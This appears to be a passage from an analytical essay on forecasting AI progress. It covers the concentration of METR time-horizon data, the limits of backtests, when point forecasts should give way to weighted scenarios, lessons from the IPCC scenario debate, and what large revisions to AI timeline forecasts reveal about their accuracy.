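The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR. This figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because METR reports time horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and 52 results is twice the number of models it measured (26). Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 58%.

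That still relies heavily on one set of tasks. Suppose each measurement has an independent error of 0.7 doublings and all of them share a further error of 0.5. Averaging 52 measurements cuts the independent part to 0.1, but the shared part stays at 0.5. An interval that treats the measurements as independent would be about five times too narrow.

### Which of these errors a backtest can reveal

A backtest can measure how much forecast error a break in the historical data caused. For example, a backtest that starts before late 2024 shows how far a straight line fell behind once reasoning models arrived. A backtest can also test a rule for changing the trend line by counting how many months the rule took to react to a break and how often it reacted to noise. However, each AI series has only one or two breaks, so the measured delay would depend heavily on those cases.

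A change in a test's tasks affects the forecast error only if the researcher forecasts from the old version's scores and checks the forecast against the new version's. The error then combines the change in AI with the change in the test, and researchers need models measured on both versions to separate the two. A backtest that uses the latest version throughout hides the part of the error caused by the change in the test.

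A backtest cannot detect an error that affects the whole series. If METR has overestimated how long people need for its longest tasks, the forecast and the outcome share the mistake, and the forecast can score well while misstating what AI can do. To find such a mistake, a second organisation would have to use its own tasks and time people on them. A backtest on models with known compute also does not show how accurate forecasts are for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

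A backtest also cannot cover trend breaks that are missing from the record, such as a long fall in compute spending or a period in which AI does most of the research. Forecasters can estimate the effects of these only from a causal model, and METR's evidence and the compute-slowdown model point in opposite directions.

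## When point forecasts should give way to scenarios

A planner preparing for 2029 has evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and good reasons to expect slower growth in compute. These lead to very different forecasts. The planner could pick one, average them, or prepare for both. Preparing for both takes more resources, so it needs a justification.

### Distributions and scenarios

A scenario set, unlike a point or distributional forecast, describes several internally consistent futures, such as one in which AI automates most research and one in which companies cut spending on compute. The set is weighted if each scenario has a probability and unweighted if none does.

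Scenarios also differ from distributions in how researchers build them, as Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) explain in slides on climate modelling. In the probabilistic method, researchers estimate a best guess and a range for every uncertain input, then use a model to calculate a range of outcomes. In the storyline method, they write a story around each major uncertainty and use it to choose consistent values for the other inputs. For instance, a story in which AI investment collapses would also have weaker demand for memory chips and therefore cheaper memory. A probabilistic model would leave out that link unless someone had built it in.

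A forecaster can combine scenarios into a single probability distribution only if each scenario has a weight. If each scenario assigns probabilities to a range of dates for a milestone, the forecaster multiplies those probabilities by the scenario's weight and adds the results for each date across scenarios to get a mixture distribution.

### The argument for switching

The case for replacing a single forecast with scenarios has four premises:

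1. The action needs a longer lead time than the forecast horizon.
2. Plausible models disagree about what will have happened by then.
3. The best action depends on which model is right.
4. No evidence yet shows which model is right.

Most large decisions about AI have lead times longer than the forecast horizons of the relevant indicators. Laws and data centers take years to complete, while training compute and the METR time horizon can be forecast less than a year ahead if the user can accept an error of a factor of 3. Chip performance per dollar can be forecast roughly two to four years ahead, so a company planning a data center can use an ordinary forecast for it. Short-term decisions, such as choosing a model for next quarter, don't require scenarios for 2030.

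Forecasting models disagree, but only plausible ones should count. Ge and colleagues' S-curve is no longer a sound basis for planning because AI has already passed the curve's ceiling, although progress could still level off at a higher level.

The premise most often false is that the disagreement affects which action is best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. A government can make these investments without settling when that will be. But strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that advanced AI will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers is based on the assumption that it will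 not.

In the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, all four curves fitted about equally well, and newer results do not show which is best either. From METR's November figure of 27 hours, the time horizon would have to double 4.8 more times to reach 730 hours, the length of the calendar month that the reanalysis seems to use. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen in about April 2028, between the dates predicted by the quadratic curve (November 2027) and the straight line (September 2028).

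Debate may not settle such questions quickly. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

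If any of the premises is false, planners have a simpler option than scenarios. They can wait for a later forecast, use the model best supported by the evidence, or take the action that is best in every case. The last premise can become false as new data come in, so planners should recheck it regularly.

### How much of the uncertainty lies between models

A forecaster can measure how much the choice of model matters. The total variance of a mixture distribution has two parts:

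total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their mean dates.

The between-model share is the second part divided by the total. It is the fraction of the variance a forecaster could expect to remove by learning which model is right.

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, three curves reach both one-month and 125-year tasks: the straight line, the power law and the quadratic. Each has a mean date and a 95% interval. If the dates follow a bell curve, dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives the standard deviation. For example, the straight line's interval for one-month tasks is 14 months wide, so the standard deviation is 3.6 months and the variance is about 13. The table gives each curve a weight of one-third.

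| | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date of the mixture | March 2028 | December 2030 |
| Average variance within curves (months squared) | 20.8 | 111 |
| Variance between curves (months squared) | 18.7 | 180 |
| Between-curve share | 47% | 62% |
| Standard deviation of the mixture | 6.3 months | 17 months |

For 125-year tasks, most of the uncertainty is about the curve's shape. The mixture's standard deviation is about 60% larger than a typical single curve's, so a planner who trusted one curve's interval would be much too confident.

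These shares depend on the width of the intervals and the choice of curves. The reanalysis's intervals are too narrow, and if the true ones were one and a half times as wide, the shares would fall to 29% and 42%. Dropping the power law, whose predictions are similar to the quadratic's, raises the shares to 58% and 73%.

One workable rule uses cut-offs of a quarter and a half. Below a quarter, the distribution from any one plausible model is usually enough, because the mixture's standard deviation is at most about 15% larger than a typical model's. Between a quarter and a half, forecasters should publish the mixture. Above a half, they should also show each model's forecast as a separate scenario if the best action differs between them. The cut-offs are conventions, and a user with more at stake could choose lower ones. Under this rule, the one-month threshold needs a mixture and the 125-year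 threshold needs separate scenarios.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A report that gave only a typical expert's range would therefore leave out the variation that comes from disagreement.

A low share doesn't make a forecast reliable, since all the models could have the same mistaken assumption. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found a related problem in a group of AI systems that forecast price movements. The systems mostly agreed about prices that then moved little, so their lower error when they agreed wasn't clear evidence of skill. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points where they agreed most and 21.1 where they disagreed most, but the error of a "no change" forecast rose almost identically,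 from 9.9 points to 21.2.

### A curve that never arrives

The calculation above leaves out the S-curve, which almost never reaches either threshold. Including it would make the average date meaningless, because a curve that never reaches a threshold has no date to average.

Suppose a forecaster gives the S-curve a weight of 25% and, to get an average anyway, treats its "never" as the year 2100. The average date for one-month tasks then moves from March 2028 to about 2046, or to about 2071 if the forecaster uses 2200 instead. None of the four curves gives a date near either average.

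The median is less sensitive. Giving the same 25% weight to curves that never reach the target moves it only from March to June 2028, whatever year stands for "never". If those curves have more than half of the weight, there is no median date, and the forecaster should say so.

The between-model share has the same problem as the average, but it works if the question has a yes-or-no answer. For each curve, the forecaster finds the probability *p* that the threshold is reached by a fixed date. With *m* as the average of these probabilities, the share is

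variance of *p* between curves / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

The three curves without a ceiling give probabilities of roughly 84% to nearly 100% that AI will reach one-month tasks by the end of 2028, and disagreement among them accounts for only about 10% of the forecast variance. Adding the S-curve, which gives a probability of about zero, raises that share to about 80%. Whether to include a ceiling therefore matters far more than the choice among the other three curves. A weight of 25% for the S-curve is probably too high, given how badly the earlier S-curve failed, but the right weight is a matter of judgement.

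### Two objections to scenarios

A mixture distribution contains more information than a set of unweighted scenarios. A government dividing a budget between preparing for fast and slow progress needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is. Without weights, it can reject only the plans that do badly in every scenario. If it chooses among the rest, it will probably rely on weights it has never written down.

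Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are, because each added detail often makes a story more convincing while adding something else that has to come true. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group judged the probability of the break alone, and another judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the break alone has to be at least as likely. A scenario of AI progress with dozens of dated events can mislead readers in the same way.

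### The climate dispute

Climate researchers argued over this choice in 2001. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had set out 40 paths for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century without ranking them by likelihood. The IPCC considered scenarios useful for complex systems that are inherently unpredictable or that scientists understand poorly.

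In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider called for an assessment of how likely global warming was. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument that, without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all possible outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

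Schneider's worry came true within three months. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities for a forecast of global warming. The IPCC had given none, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely and found warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C between 1990 and 2100. Equal weighting favors the kinds of future that appear most often in the set. Ten versions of a high-emission future would get ten times the weight of a single low-emission one. In the mixture of METR curves, the power law and the quadratic likewise give extra weight to one kind of future.

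The case against assigning probabilities was also strong. The IPCC report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted and documented well enough to pass review. Some researchers describe the climate problem as one of "deep uncertainty", which the *Fourth Assessment Report* defines as existing when the models, their parameters and their interactions are unknown or contested. A probability given under those conditions may express little more than the expert's opinion.

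Probabilities suit AI forecasts a few years ahead better than forecasts of emissions in 2100, because forecasters will soon be able to score the AI forecasts and adjust. The sensible compromise is to publish each model's distribution separately from the weights assigned to the models. Readers who distrust the weights can then replace them, and readers with no view can use them instead of assuming that all the models are equally likely.

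### Decisions that need only a rough probability

Researchers have also developed ways to make decisions without agreed probabilities. Morgan, writing about climate assessment, recommends limiting the range of possible answers and looking for strategies that are likely to be robust under uncertainty. In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts test each strategy against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it. They can compare strategies by regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

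In the invented example below, a government is deciding how quickly to build a centre for testing AI systems. The figures are total costs, including any damage that better testing would have prevented.

| Strategy | Fast progress | Medium progress | Stalled progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start small, expand if AI reaches a set threshold | 16 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
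| Wait | 40 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

Starting small has the lowest maximum regret, although it is the best strategy in only one of the three futures. The same table shows how precisely the government needs to estimate the probability of fast progress. If medium progress has a 30% chance, starting small has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of fast progress is between about 1% and 43%. Officials who disagree over whether that chance is 10% or 35% can therefore still agree to start small.

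One weakness of minimizing maximum regret is that a single extreme scenario can decide the result. If someone added a scenario in which starting small cost 100 and building in full cost 10, building in full would have the lowest maximum regret, however unlikely that scenario was. Choosing which scenarios to include is therefore an informal way of assigning probabilities.

In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed connecting scenarios with short-range forecasts. Planners write scenarios for the distant future, then look for events in the next months or years that would be more likely in one scenario than in another. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of those events, and planners use the estimates and the outcomes to judge which scenario the world is heading towards. Their method suits AI indicators because forecasts of them have shown some skill a few months ahead but little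 evidence of skill several years ahead.

The warning may still come late. If the METR time horizon grew at a constant exponential rate from 27 hours to the 730 hours that the quadratic curve predicts for November 2027, it would reach about 140 hours by May 2027. With the straight line's doubling time of 4.3 months, it would reach about 70 hours by then. That gap is one doubling, which is no larger than METR's usual error bars. By November 2027 the gap would be two doublings and easier to detect, but on the faster path AI would already have reached the threshold.

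Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when AI systems have largely automated more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, since AI has already passed examinations and saturated benchmarks without dramatic changes in policy. They warn that the fastest scenarios may leave little time to observe and adjust, so some preparation has to start before the evidence is clear.

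### The record of long-range forecasts

Unweighted scenarios would be harder to defend if experts were good at forecasting decades ahead, but there is little evidence on whether they are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Some were too vague to check. For example, one from 1964 was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and its accuracy depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

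Most forecasters also had not stated how confident they were, and their forecasts could rarely be compared with a simple baseline. Many had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. The best-designed forecasting studies mostly covered lead times of months or a few years, so they provide little evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence four years later. It scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. Their predictions were graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event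 happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons and non-specialists 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. They had no advantage on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. Errors grew 2.5 times faster with lead time for borders than for nuclear weapons, so the predictability of one subject over 25 years is a poor guide to that of another.

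The samples were small. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Just three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Three-quarters or more of the cases would show no change in 25 years, whereas the METR time horizon has been doubling within months. The results are good evidence that long-range forecasting is not always futile, but they hardly support precise dates for AI milestones.

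In the same study, averaging many people's forecasts helped most at the 25-year horizon, where much of the disagreement seems to have been noise. This supports using a mixture of forecasts when forecasters disagree because their judgements are noisy. It gives less support for averaging models that assume different causes of progress, because their disagreement is not random.

The other result concerns rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). A good record on ordinary outcomes is therefore limited evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, and a planner may reasonably prepare for a damaging scenario that good forecasters consider unlikely.

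### Scenarios of AI progress

"AI 2027", the best-known AI scenario, shows how a story can hide the uncertainty of the forecast behind it. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains where the scenario's date came from. The group asked several forecasters when AI would code as well as the best humans, and used probability distributions for inputs such as the METR time horizon AI would need to reach that level. One forecaster's 80% interval for that input ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours.

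The forecasts behind AI 2027 peaked around 2027, but their medians were later because the distributions had long tails. Eli Lifland's median was December 2028, Nikola Jurkovic's was October 2027, and the average for the forecasting company FutureSearch was January 2032. The year in the title was thus the most likely single year for the milestone, not the year by which it was more likely than not to have happened. The title also doesn't show that the medians were more than four years apart.

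The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has instead published a set of scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration. Readers of such a set are less likely to be persuaded that any one path will happen, though they may still assume that the middle scenarios are the most likely.

Sarma and colleagues group expert opinion into three types. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's methods to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most economically valuable work, by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and may take until the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" accept that the technology may come quickly but expect the economy to change slowly. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing plans against all three views instead of choosing one. They rate trends in compute and investment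 as highly robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also acknowledge that AI progress could stagnate for a long time but don't develop that scenario, so a planner who relied on the three types alone could overlook it.

### 2027 and 2050

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast back to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

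Most of their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on data from Anthropic itself, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, several of the dates will be too early.

Six months earlier, a much larger panel had given far later dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel also had to agree that it existed.

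The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to 40%, and the median date moves to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

An AI researcher that outperforms the best humans could exist years before an affordable system that does every office job, so 2027 and 2050 are dates for different events. The AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is a closer match to the panel's. It sets a stricter performance standard but does not require a low price, a commercial release or a vote. These differences in definition can hardly explain why Lifland and colleagues put at least a 35% chance on such AI before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of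 AGI by 2039.

The panel's near-term forecasts already look too cautious. In the same survey, experts expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but at the old doubling time of seven months, it would do so in early 2027. This supports giving less weight to the panel's later dates for AGI, but it doesn't justify adopting 2027, because AGI requires more than software tasks that can be scored automatically.

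A planner who averaged 2027 and 2050 would get 2038 or 2039. A plan for that date would be far too late if the AI Futures Project is right, and more than a decade early if the panel's median is right. When a policy depends on timing, the planner would do better to treat the two views as separate scenarios and ask what each would require in the next year.

### What large revisions reveal

The size of a forecast revision gives some information about accuracy before anyone knows the outcome. If two forecasts of the same event are *R* years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by *R*/2 years or more. A revision is not a failure in itself, because forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence.

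Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. At least one of these dates must be off by six and a half years or more. For the full automation of labour, the median moved from 2164 to 2116, so one of those dates is wrong by at least 24 years. Changing only a question's framing could shift answers by 10 to 15 years, so these revisions may reflect sensitivity to framing as much as new evidence.

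The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", changed his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, so at least one of those dates is wrong by at least a year and a half. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. At that time Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

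In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They now take METR's report to imply a speed-up of that size. Either something unlikely happened, the model's range was too narrow, or METR's estimate is too high. If Anthropic's overall rate of progress rose only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold.

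One surprise can't establish a forecast horizon, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen about one time in 25. But together with the earlier revisions, it suggests that the group could not reliably predict such milestones to within a year when forecasting one to three years ahead. Forecasts that stay the same for years don't show that milestones are predictable, because the forecasts may be accurate or the forecasters may simply not be updating them.

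The new forecast has a shorter lead time than the old ones, which is a reason to expect a smaller error. It may still be hard to score, because a company could develop a superhuman AI researcher without announcing it, and because the forecast doesn't apply if developers slow down, as Lifland and colleagues are urging them to do.
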